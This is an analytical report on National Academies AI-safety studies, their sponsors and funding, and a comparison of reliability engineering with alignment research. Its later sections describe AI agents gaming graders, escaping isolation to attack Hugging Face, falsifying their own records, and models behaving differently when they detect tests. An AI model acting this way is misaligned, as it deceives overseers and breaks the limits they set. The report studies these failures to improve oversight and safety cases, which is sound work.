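The Board on Human-Systems Integration, which oversaw the teaming study, probably added to this effect. According to the National Academies, the board's general funding came from NASA, the Army Research Laboratory and two professional societies, one for human factors and one for human resources. The committee's chair and one other member also sat on the board. A board of computer scientists might have picked a different committee, and that committee would probably have written more about models and less about human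 attention.

A committee with nine months can answer a narrow question more usefully than a broad one, but a reader with only one of the reports will miss what the others cover. For example, a power company that relied only on the 2025 machine learning report would learn a lot about vision networks but very little about its own control room staff.

Who sponsors a study also affects who can act on its advice. The Air Force asked for the 2023 testing report and has the authority to carry out its recommendations. The National Academies committee on safety-critical machine learning wrote mainly for researchers but hoped governments and standards bodies would also find its work useful. Its boldest proposal, that manufacturers show a system is safe before broad use, would need a regulator to enforce it, and no regulator commissioned the study.

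### People, models and attackers

The 2025 committee left the human role and security to other studies. The teaming report covers people in depth but has little on attackers. The 2023 testing report comes closest to covering people, models and attackers, with recommendations on all three, but it treats them separately. No study in the series examines in depth how the three interact.

A made-up case shows why that matters. A program labels 1,000 vehicles for a surveillance aircraft's crew and gets 50 wrong by accident. The crew notices 30 of the mistakes, mainly because the program reports low confidence in them. An enemy then paints ten other vehicles with a pattern that makes the program confidently label them as farm trucks.

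The crew catches only one of the ten because it has learned to check only the doubtful labels. An analyst who had tested the program and the crew separately would expect the crew to catch six. The attack exploits the crew's habits as much as the program's weakness. To find this out, the Air Force would have to test a real crew with the real program against people trying to fool both.

The committees' advice can conflict. The human-AI teaming committee thought displays should tell operators how confident a system is. That helps against accidental errors, but it makes operators easier to deceive during an attack. Designers need not hide the confidence score, but somebody should check whether an attacker can manipulate it.

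### Two studies of misuse

Most of the series deals with AI that fails at its intended job, but the life sciences and cybersecurity studies deal mainly with AI that works well for someone who wants to do harm. In that case, greater reliability increases the risk. A program that finds software flaws 90 percent of the time is more useful to both defenders and attackers than one that finds them 50 percent of the time.

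President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required the Defense Department to contract with the National Academies for the life sciences study. The committee found in early 2025 that AI tools could help design toxins and other fairly simple molecules but could not design a completely new virus. It thought the main obstacle was a lack of suitable training data, so it wanted the government to watch for new datasets that might provide it. It also concluded that AI could improve US biosecurity, for example by speeding up work on medical countermeasures. The finding about viruses applied to the tools of that time and needs regular review.

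The cybersecurity consultation is much smaller. Bliss and two other specialists are solely responsible for the text, and two of the three are at universities. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes AI as a turning point, with risks in the near term and possible benefits later. Defenders already faced opponents who were faster and used fewer resources. In ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem* (2026), Bliss recalls that launching a sophisticated attack used to take a fairly sophisticated attacker.

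The main conclusion is that security has to improve across society, through better software, faster responses to threats and more sharing of threat information (Galvin, 2026, *AI will elevate near term cybersecurity risks*, National Academies news release). Rapid expert consultations are not allowed to contain policy recommendations, but "security has to improve" is very close to one. In practice, the format seems mainly to prevent authors from telling a named agency what to do or how much to spend.

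The National Academies now give these two studies more publicity than the work on reliability. In September 2026, Kearney summarised the institution's recent work for readers worried about the risks of the newest AI models. He named the editorial on research, a 2025 report on AI and jobs, the life sciences report and the cybersecurity consultation. He did not mention the teaming report, the testing report or the 2025 report on safety-critical machine learning, though the last was less than a year old.

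Kearney's choice of examples suggests that the institution publicly associates AI safety more with misuse and social change than with engineering. However, a short feature article is not an official ranking, and readers frightened by news about powerful chatbots may not be thinking about car cameras. Two of the four examples, the editorial and the consultation, are not consensus reports.

### Whether sponsors influenced the answers

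Of the two committees the Air Force paid, one doubted AI's abilities in unfamiliar situations and the other criticised the Air Force's own testing. These findings suggest that sponsors did not control the conclusions.

Several conclusions also recur across studies with different sponsors. Contributors to both the Air Force teaming report and the health code doubted that people could reliably catch a machine's mistakes. The Air Force's testing committee and the committee funded by Open Philanthropy both wanted tests of whole systems, not just models. Sponsor influence probably doesn't explain this agreement, because the sponsors are so different.

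This agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it looks because the people involved overlap, so some of it may reflect a shared circle of experts rather than independent confirmation. Missy Cummings served on the teaming committee and spoke at a NIST workshop. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft co-wrote both the editorial on generative AI and the health code. Barbara Grosz chaired the study of computing research and later helped oversee the review of the 2025 machine learning report. Robert Sproull helped oversee the reviews of both Air Force reports.

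Sponsors may have had a subtler influence. The reports criticise what sponsors do now but usually recommend that they do more of it. The committees gave the research laboratory a list of research to fund and told the test organisation that it needed more test infrastructure. No committee told its sponsor to abandon a use of AI altogether. In her preface to the teaming report, Endsley thanked the laboratory for its "partnership" and described the goal as effective use of AI in future defence operations.

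The statement of task can explain this without any pressure on the committee. Experts asked what research would improve military teams have no natural place to say that the military should keep AI out of some decisions. The same people could have reached a different answer if they had been asked a different question. The evidence therefore suggests that sponsors influenced the conclusions mainly through the questions.

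### Committee members from AI companies

The National Academies' conflict-of-interest rules allow company employees to serve on consensus committees. When the 2023 study ended, two of the 11 remaining committee members worked for NVIDIA and Intel, and a member from the defence company Raytheon had left in December 2022, according to the National Academies. The proportion of company employees was similar on the 2025 machine learning committee (two of 10) and the computing research committee (three of 14).

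No member of the two Air Force committees or the 2025 machine learning committee worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. This avoided an obvious conflict of interest but left the committees without anyone from the companies that build many of the most capable models. That was probably a small loss for studies of aircraft, cars and power grids. A study of general-purpose AI agents would face a harder choice, because a few companies hold much of the evidence.

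Professors can also benefit from a committee's advice, because a research agenda encourages funders to offer grants that the professors who wrote it are well placed to apply for. The conflict-of-interest rules do little about this, since nobody can predict who will win a grant that doesn't exist yet. This benefit may partly explain why committees find it easier to list research needs than to say which ones funders should leave out.

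The health code had looser protection against conflicts of interest. The National Academy of Medicine required the code's authors to disclose their employers, their financial interests, and any relevant interests of close associates and family. Disclosure lets readers discount an author's advice, but it doesn't remove anyone from the group. One member of the code's working groups came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

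### Disputes over donors

The conflict-of-interest rules apply to committee members, but not to the institution's choice of donors. In 2023 the *New York Times* reported that the National Academies had accepted about $19 million from members of the Sackler family, owners of the company that made the opioid painkiller OxyContin, while advising the government on opioids. Such donors can create doubt about a report even if they didn't sponsor it.

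The current disputes are about climate science. *Trump Proposes Defunding National Academies* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in April 2026, Republicans in Congress objected to the private sponsors of a committee on extreme weather, including the Bezos Earth Fund and the Heising-Simons Foundation. They said these foundations had "progressive environmental leanings" and complained that several committee members had been involved in climate lawsuits. The National Academies had removed one member in January 2025, on the day an oil industry blog criticised her comments about such lawsuits.

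The complaint about the foundations is weak by itself because it doesn't identify a finding that the foundations changed. A more substantial complaint concerns a chapter on climate science in a manual for federal judges, which the National Academies publish with the Federal Judicial Center. Pielke's *"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies* describes emails that a House committee released. By his account, the Academies invited a lawyer who works on climate cases to write the chapter, the Center removed him over a possible conflict of interest, and he then kept contributing to the drafts without being a named author.

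Pielke is a strong critic of the chapter, and the manual is not a consensus study. But if his account is right, it shows that rules about named authors achieve little if an excluded person can still write part of the text. An AI company's employee could influence a technical chapter in the same way, and readers would have no way of knowing.

### Open Philanthropy as the difficult case

Open Philanthropy, which paid for the 2025 machine learning report, changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has long funded research on the risk of very advanced AI causing a global catastrophe.

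Critics say the foundation has too much influence on AI policy. Politico reported in 2023 that it was funding fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. The critics thought this drew lawmakers' attention towards speculative disasters and away from present harms such as bias. Some also suspected it would help the leading AI companies, because the rules those lawmakers were considering could be hard for smaller competitors to meet.

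The committee excluded the wider AI risks for which its sponsor is best known. The report therefore does little to support the charge that the foundation funded the study to get the National Academies to endorse its fears about advanced AI.

The foundation may still have influenced the study. It could discuss the statement of task before the committee existed, so it presumably accepted the narrow scope. It had also helped to fund the National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning-enabled systems, so it was already interested in ordinary engineering safety. A finding that current machine learning falls short of safety standards also supports the foundation's general view that AI needs more safety research.

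The proposal that manufacturers show safety before broad use resembles a rule that some people who worry about advanced AI want for the largest models, but the committee didn't need a foundation to suggest it. Aircraft makers and drug companies have worked under such rules for decades, and the committee included people with long experience of aircraft and robots.

The study probably happened because the foundation paid for it, but there is no good evidence that the foundation determined the committee's findings. Funding still gives sponsors power over which subjects are studied. Nobody paid for an equally thorough consensus study of, for example, the harm that chatbots do to their users. The National Academies could make such influence easier to judge by publishing each sponsor's original request beside the final statement of task.

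### Fewer federal contracts

Private donors matter more now because the National Academies have lost a lot of government work. They have lost more than 50 federal contracts and cut their staff from 1,200 to 1,000, according to *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding* (Zhang, 2026). Spending at the National Research Council, which runs the institution's studies, fell from $205 million in 2024 to $189 million in 2025. Spending on its direct work, such as committee meetings and staff pay, fell by 14 percent.

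The Trump administration caused only part of this. In 2025, Wadman reported in *National Academies, staggering from Trump cuts, on brink of dramatic downsizing* that the institution had run deficits of $63 million in 2022 and $40 million in 2023. A hiring freeze and much higher membership dues helped it reach a small surplus by 2025. The institution warned Zhang that a year's spending partly reflects older contracts, so the figures do not measure exactly how much new work it has lost.

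The Council spent 27 percent less from the National Science Foundation in 2025 than in 2024 and 20 percent less from NASA, but 10 percent more from the Department of Energy. Another study like the one the National Science Foundation sponsored on responsible computing research would now compete for less money.

Foundations can't fully replace this support, because each consensus study needs a board and experienced staff, whoever pays for it. Randy Schekman, who chairs a current consensus study, told Zhang that staff shortages have affected even work funded mostly by private donors. The National Academies also merged five divisions into two centres with fewer boards.

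Private funding may work best when it isn't tied to a particular question. The Needleman fund supports a general programme for quick advice, which produced the cybersecurity consultation. The donor didn't have to commission that topic, so there is much less reason to worry that a sponsor shaped the question. But such a fund is more likely to lead to short papers by a few authors than to another two-year study of machine learning.

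The National Academies could lose far more. In July 2026, President Trump told officials to consider suspending or debarring the institution, which would stop it from receiving new federal contracts and grants. *Republican Lawmakers Suggest Cutting Off Funding for National Academies* (Zhang, 2026) had already reported White House interest in the idea in May. By early September, Republican attorneys general from 25 states had asked more agencies to do the same (AIP, *The Week of September 7, 2026*, 2026). The dispute was unresolved at the end of September. The lawyer David Robbins said the process "gets complicated when the president weighs in with an apparent conclusion" (Federal News Network, *A dispute involving the National Academies*, 2026).

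This is more direct pressure than anything visible in the Open Philanthropy case. In August the National Academies agreed to review how the disputed climate chapter was written (Clark, 2026, *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process*). The released emails may justify a review by themselves, and the three presidents reaffirmed their support for climate science. But the Academies agreed to the review after their funding was threatened, and future AI committees will know that.

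Six of the ten entries in the table had federal funding. Debarment would prevent the Air Force, NIST and other agencies from commissioning new work of this kind, leaving foundations, companies and the National Academies, using its own funds, to decide which AI risks get a study.

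## Reliability engineering and AI alignment research compared

Box S-1 of the 2025 report on safety-critical machine learning briefly discusses the wider debate about AI safety. There, the National Academies committee limits "safety" to physical harm but adds that the concerns outside its scope may still "deserve urgent and serious consideration".

The box describes the wider concerns as less well defined than the committee's own and gives privacy, fairness and economic inequality as examples. It doesn't mention the central concern of alignment research, that a capable AI system might pursue goals its developers and users did not intend. Such a system could also cause physical harm, for example if it ran a power grid with the wrong goal. That case would fall within the committee's scope, so the boundary between the two fields is less clear than the box suggests.

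### Two vocabularies for similar problems

Reliability engineers and alignment researchers have separate names for several related problems.

| Reliability engineering | Example | Alignment research | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard: a condition that can lead to harm | A car follows a lorry too closely | Misaligned goal: an aim the developers did not intend | A sales agent wants signatures, even from customers who misunderstand the contract |
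| Specification by training data | The training images include no wheelchair users | Reward misspecification: the training rewards something other than what the developers want | A chatbot earns approval by agreeing with its users |
| Distribution shift | A camera system trained in summer meets snow | Goal misgeneralization: the system learns a goal that matched the intended one only in training | A game-playing program runs to where the coin used to be |
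| Validation | A hospital tests a sepsis alert on its own patients | Alignment evaluation: a test of what a model does when misbehaving would help it | Researchers check whether a model cheats at a puzzle |

A hazard usually stays the same, so engineers can deal with the risk of a car hitting a lorry by making the car keep its distance. A misaligned goal differs because it can produce new hazards as people remove the old ones. If a company bans long contracts because its AI sales agent misleads customers about them, the agent may start misleading customers about short ones.

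When a system learns by trial and error as well as from examples, the reward is a large part of its specification. The National Academies committee mentions sycophancy, the tendency of language models to say what the user seems to want, but doesn't connect it to rewards. People often rate agreeable answers highly, so training on their ratings can encourage flattery. More training on a bad reward can make a chatbot flatter users more, whereas the camera system that has seen no wheelchair users would benefit from more images of them.

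Distribution shift and goal misgeneralization are the closest match. In the standard example of goal misgeneralization, a program learns a video game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers move the coin, the program runs past it to the end. It learned to go right for the same reason that the bear detector learned to rely on snow, and more varied training would help both. But the program still plays skilfully, so a monitor that checks for clumsy play would not detect the failure.

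Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* describes a typical alignment evaluation. A model has 15 guesses to find a number between 1 and 1,024, and after each guess it is told "higher" or "lower", but this reply is wrong 30 percent of the time. Ten reliable replies would be enough, but each unreliable one carries about an eighth as much information. Fifteen of them carry less information than two reliable replies, so an honest attempt will usually fail. The researchers told the model not to cheat, and in one version they also said it could give up. Google's Gemini model still frequently looked up the answer or got around the puzzle in some other way.

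The hospital wants to know how often its alert is wrong, while the Google DeepMind researchers wanted to know what a model does when it can't complete a task honestly. Engineers have not needed to ask that second question about mechanical parts such as brakes.

### Failures aimed at the safeguards

Mechanical parts such as brake pads do not try to deceive the people who inspect them. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers usually concentrate on harm from the intended use of a system, not from adversarial use. Other engineers plan for attackers, but Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety and security have historically been separate fields.

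In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

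The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many could pass only by cheating, because mistakes in the test had made their tasks impossible. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified parts of their own record, though only on a small scale, whereas accident investigators normally assume that a machine doesn't alter its own records.

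METR acknowledges the limits of its investigation. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. It did not pay METR, but it gave the investigators free use of its models, and they used about $400,000 worth. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the account of motives.

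The incident is also weak evidence of how often ordinary agents behave this way. OpenAI had given these agents hacking tasks, and one of the models was unusually persistent. Most of the tens of thousands of agents launched apparently never joined the board. But the incident does refute the assumption that an AI system will fail without regard to the safeguards around it.

### Copies that fail together

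Engineers checking whether redundant parts, like a car's sensors, could fail together normally look for shared causes such as snow or a common power supply. AI agents can also fail together because they tell one another what they have found.

Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way to cheat. If the agents are isolated, on average about one of them will be able to cheat. If they share what they learn, all 1,200 will be able to cheat once any of them finds the way, and there is a 70 percent chance that at least one will. The average number able to cheat is then about 840.

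METR also found that some agents risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to get information for the group. The group then reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. Standard reliability calculations do not account for a part that accepts its own failure to help other parts fail.

These agents were not safeguards, so the incident doesn't show that AI monitors would fail together. A developer that uses one model to watch another still needs to find out whether this happens. The most direct way would be to count how often a model and its monitor, or two different monitors, both miss the same misbehaviour.

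### Behaviour under test and in use

A wing bends the same way whether or not an engineer is measuring it, and flight testing depends on that. A language model may behave differently if it detects a test. Researchers call the ability to detect tests *evaluation awareness*.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read the records and answered up to five yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. Each record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

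The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the area under the curve, the measure used earlier for sepsis alerts. Random guessing would score 0.5. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than older models from the same company.

However, the models may partly have been recognising a writing style. In a separate comparison of records from real use, Li and colleagues found that the identity of the model that wrote a record explained 11 percent of the variation in scores. They only partly corrected for this. The models in the study were also asked directly whether they were looking at a test, but a model that can answer correctly may not think about the question unprompted, or may not act on the answer.

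Other results suggest that some models recognise tests and behave differently in them. Li and colleagues cite an Apollo Research study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of runs designed to detect scheming, the covert pursuit of goals a model's developers did not intend. According to Anthropic, the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent during its training. The best evidence that this awareness affects behaviour, rather than merely accompanying it, is that several teams altered the internal signals associated with it and found that the model's behaviour in safety tests changed.

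According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model's frequent mentions of being tested made the results unreliable. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie their model release decisions to risk thresholds that rely on such tests.

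Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests without misbehaving. If it behaves the same way in use, its developers can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves less than 0.3 percent of the time in similar situations. But if it recognises 800 of the tests as tests and always behaves well when it does, only the other 200 provide evidence, and the developers may not know which those are. The limit then rises to 1.5 percent.

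A test can overstate misbehaviour as well as understate it. Google DeepMind found that Gemini behaved better when it took a situation for a trap or a safety test, but worse when it took it for a puzzle or a simulation without real consequences. The team chose three sets of tests because Gemini's results were striking, and it had no direct evidence that Gemini's interpretation of the situation caused its behaviour. Even so, one counterexample is enough to show that developers can't simply assume a test result is a lower limit on the danger.

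Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that the share of misaligned outcomes in one of OpenAI's computer-use tests fell from 18.8 percent with the previous model to 3.4 percent with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor, because the model had begun to detect when it was being studied and to change its explanations. The lower rate is probably good news, but the difficulty of monitoring Astra's reasoning is a reason to trust it less.

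### A domain nobody can list

The National Academies committee concedes that the operational domain is harder to define for foundation models, which can produce content on a "seemingly endless" range of topics.

If a user can make any of 20 kinds of request at each of ten turns, there are about 10 trillion possible conversations, too many to test them all. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that tests with a single prompt may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. Engineers never test every possible input to a car either. They group similar situations and test some from each group, but this works only if they know which differences matter.

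An agent can also change its own surroundings. Bad weather can take a car outside the conditions it was designed for, whereas OpenAI's agents left theirs through their own actions. Limiting what such a system can access makes more sense than listing every situation it might encounter.

### The system-safety reply

Some engineers would say that none of this is new to them. Nancy Leveson of MIT, whose book *Engineering a Safer World* the National Academies committee cites, treats safety as a problem of control. She argues that an accident can happen even when every component works as its designers intended, because the system fails to keep the components within safe limits. Researchers who apply her methods to AI therefore start with the losses they want to prevent, then work out what limits the system needs to avoid those losses.

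On this view, the engineer writes a constraint, such as "no agent under test may affect a computer outside the test", and asks how each part of the system could violate it. The engineer treats the agent as one untrusted part among many and doesn't need to know its goals. The 2025 committee took a similar view of learned components.

The Hugging Face incident supports this reply quite well. The agents could communicate because they shared an internal service that did not isolate its users, and a hazard analysis might have found that weakness without any theory of AI goals. OpenAI's response was also ordinary system safety. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that OpenAI now trains its leading models without live internet access and uses several layers of protection so that it doesn't depend on any one of them. The company regularly has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

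The case for treating a model as an untrusted component is weaker once people start using it. A company can cut a training cluster off from the internet, but a coding agent that can't reach anything is of little use to a programmer. The more access a system has, the more its safety depends on the model itself. OpenAI accepts that alignment becomes more important as models gain broader access.

Control also requires accurate information about the system being controlled. A nuclear operator who can't trust the temperature gauge can't run the reactor safely, and an agent that alters its own record creates the same problem for its operators. Leveson's approach can describe this danger, but engineers still need alignment researchers to measure how often agents alter their records and to find signals that an agent can't easily alter.

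### Safety cases for AI models

The clearest borrowing between the two fields is the safety case, engineers' structured argument that a system is safe enough. Feakins and colleagues, safety assurance researchers at the University of York, say it was formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers start the document early in development and revise it until the system is retired.

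A safety case for training AI agents might start with the claim that the agents will not damage any outside computer. The argument could be that the agents cannot reach the internet, and that if one did find a way out, monitors would stop it before it did harm. The evidence could include escape attempts by the company's strongest existing models and records of how quickly the monitors raised the alarm. Setting out the case this way exposes a weak point, because the training may produce a model more capable than any that tested the barriers.

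*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should be able to explain why they think their most capable systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and that the UK's AI Security Institute has made them a research priority.

Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" more than the engineering practice behind it. Most published AI safety cases justify releasing a finished model on the grounds that tests have found no serious problem. An airliner, by contrast, is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. One published template gives evidence for the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but no argument for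 why that evidence supports the claim.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, partly answers the first criticism. It proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and was holding back its GPT-6.1 Astra model to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

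Starting at the training stage is an improvement, but the reviewers OpenAI names are its own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board. In aviation, a regulator can reject the manufacturer's argument, which gives the manufacturer a stronger reason to find the flaws first.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was also one of METR's investigators, objects to safety cases because he thinks they harm people's reasoning. He would rather developers focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case does collect evidence about risk throughout development, and that their field uses the term "paper safety" for a document written afterwards to confirm a decision. Both could be right, because the document's usefulness depends on whether anyone is free to conclude that the system is unsafe.

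Long raises a more basic objection. A safety case begins by drawing a boundary between the system and its environment, and he argues that doing this for advanced AI immediately runs into unsolved scientific problems. For example, if an agent can install software and give work to other agents, it isn't obvious which of that software and which of those agents belong inside the boundary. A developer can still choose a boundary and defend it, but the choice would affect which risks the developer is responsible for.

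### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to prove that an AI system is safe rather than infer it from tests. *Science of Safe AI* cites one such proposal, *Towards guaranteed safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024). It combines a mathematical model of the world the AI acts on, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that, according to the model, the AI's actions will lead only to acceptable outcomes.

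A power grid is a promising case because engineers have good equations for how voltages respond to switching and can state the acceptable voltages as numbers. The verifier could check each action an AI proposes and block any it can't prove safe. This approach is attractive mainly because nobody would need to understand the AI or trust its motives.

Critics object that such a proof is only as reliable as the model of the world it uses. There are no reliable equations for predicting how a conversation will affect a person or everything that might follow from a piece of advice. *Science of Safe AI*, which came out of a workshop, describes similar obstacles. Properties that depend on meaning often have no mathematical form, guarantees require assumptions about the environment, and strong limits on the behaviour of large language models are difficult to prove.

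The critics are probably right about general-purpose assistants for now. The proposal is much more plausible for AI systems that control well-understood machines through a narrow set of commands, and reliability engineers already know these systems best.

### The National Science Foundation's attempt to join the fields

The National Science Foundation set up its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors. In 2023 and 2024, the NSF chose projects on the safety of autonomous systems that learn. Most of the researchers came from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods, the use of mathematics to prove that a system meets its specification.

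*Science of Safe AI* describes a February 2025 meeting that included researchers who study language models and the theory of machine learning. Participants split into four groups, on defining safety, designing for it, analysing it, and attacks and defences. They found that people were using "safety" in three senses. For a control engineer, a drone is safe if it never enters a dangerous state, such as hitting the ceiling. For someone who works on attacks, it must withstand deliberate interference. Others asked whether the people around the drone can understand it and anticipate what it will do.

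The participants agreed that safety depends on the setting. A robot that spills water is a nuisance in a laboratory but may cause a fall in the home of someone who needs care. They also warned that designing for an exaggerated worst case can make a system so cautious that it becomes less safe.

None of the three meanings quite covers a model that works against its own developer's safeguards. The report mentions rogue actors among groups of agents, but its outlook on such groups is fairly hopeful. It says that cooperating agents might learn one another's strengths and defend themselves against attacks. Seventeen months later, OpenAI's agents cooperated in much this way to carry out an attack. No participant in the workshop is listed as affiliated with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so it connected two academic fields more than it connected engineers with the companies that build the most capable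 models.

### What each field lacks

Alignment research has no agreed level of tolerable risk, which makes Astra's 3.4 percent hard to interpret. If that rate held in use, a service that completed a million tasks a day would produce 34,000 misaligned outcomes daily. That might be acceptable if the agent ignored formatting requests, but not if it deleted customers' files. Companies design such tests to provoke misbehaviour, so the rate in use is probably much lower, but an engineer would want to know how much lower and how bad the worst cases were.

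AI alignment research also lacks routine accident investigation by outsiders. After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for independent researchers to investigate the root causes, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's team had six days on site and was there at OpenAI's invitation, whereas airlines don't decide whether anyone may investigate their crashes.

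Safety culture is another gap. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned in protest, is quoted in Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* arguing that rules and laws won't be enough without a change in culture. Feakins and colleagues suggest that arguments about an organisation's culture matter more as systems become more capable and less transparent, because more is left to the judgment of the people who run them. Some other work on AI safety cases has implied that such arguments matter only for less capable systems. Robinson's account is one person's view of one company, but it fits the argument by Feakins and colleagues better.

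Reliability engineering lacks a way to test a system that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Its standard calculations treat a passed test as evidence about future behaviour, with no correction for this recognition. Alignment researchers have begun to measure it and to look for signs of it inside models. They also have terms for a system that is highly competent at the wrong task, a problem that an engineer looking only for faults could easily miss.

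Alignment research adds little to the safety case for a camera that detects pedestrians, because the camera has no meaningful goals. Combining the two fields matters most when a capable agent controls physical equipment. Before a power company lets an AI agent switch its lines, engineers should set a limit on how often it may cause a blackout and build barriers that hold even if the agent is wrong. Someone also has to check that the agent's good performance in the simulator didn't depend on recognising that it was in a simulation.
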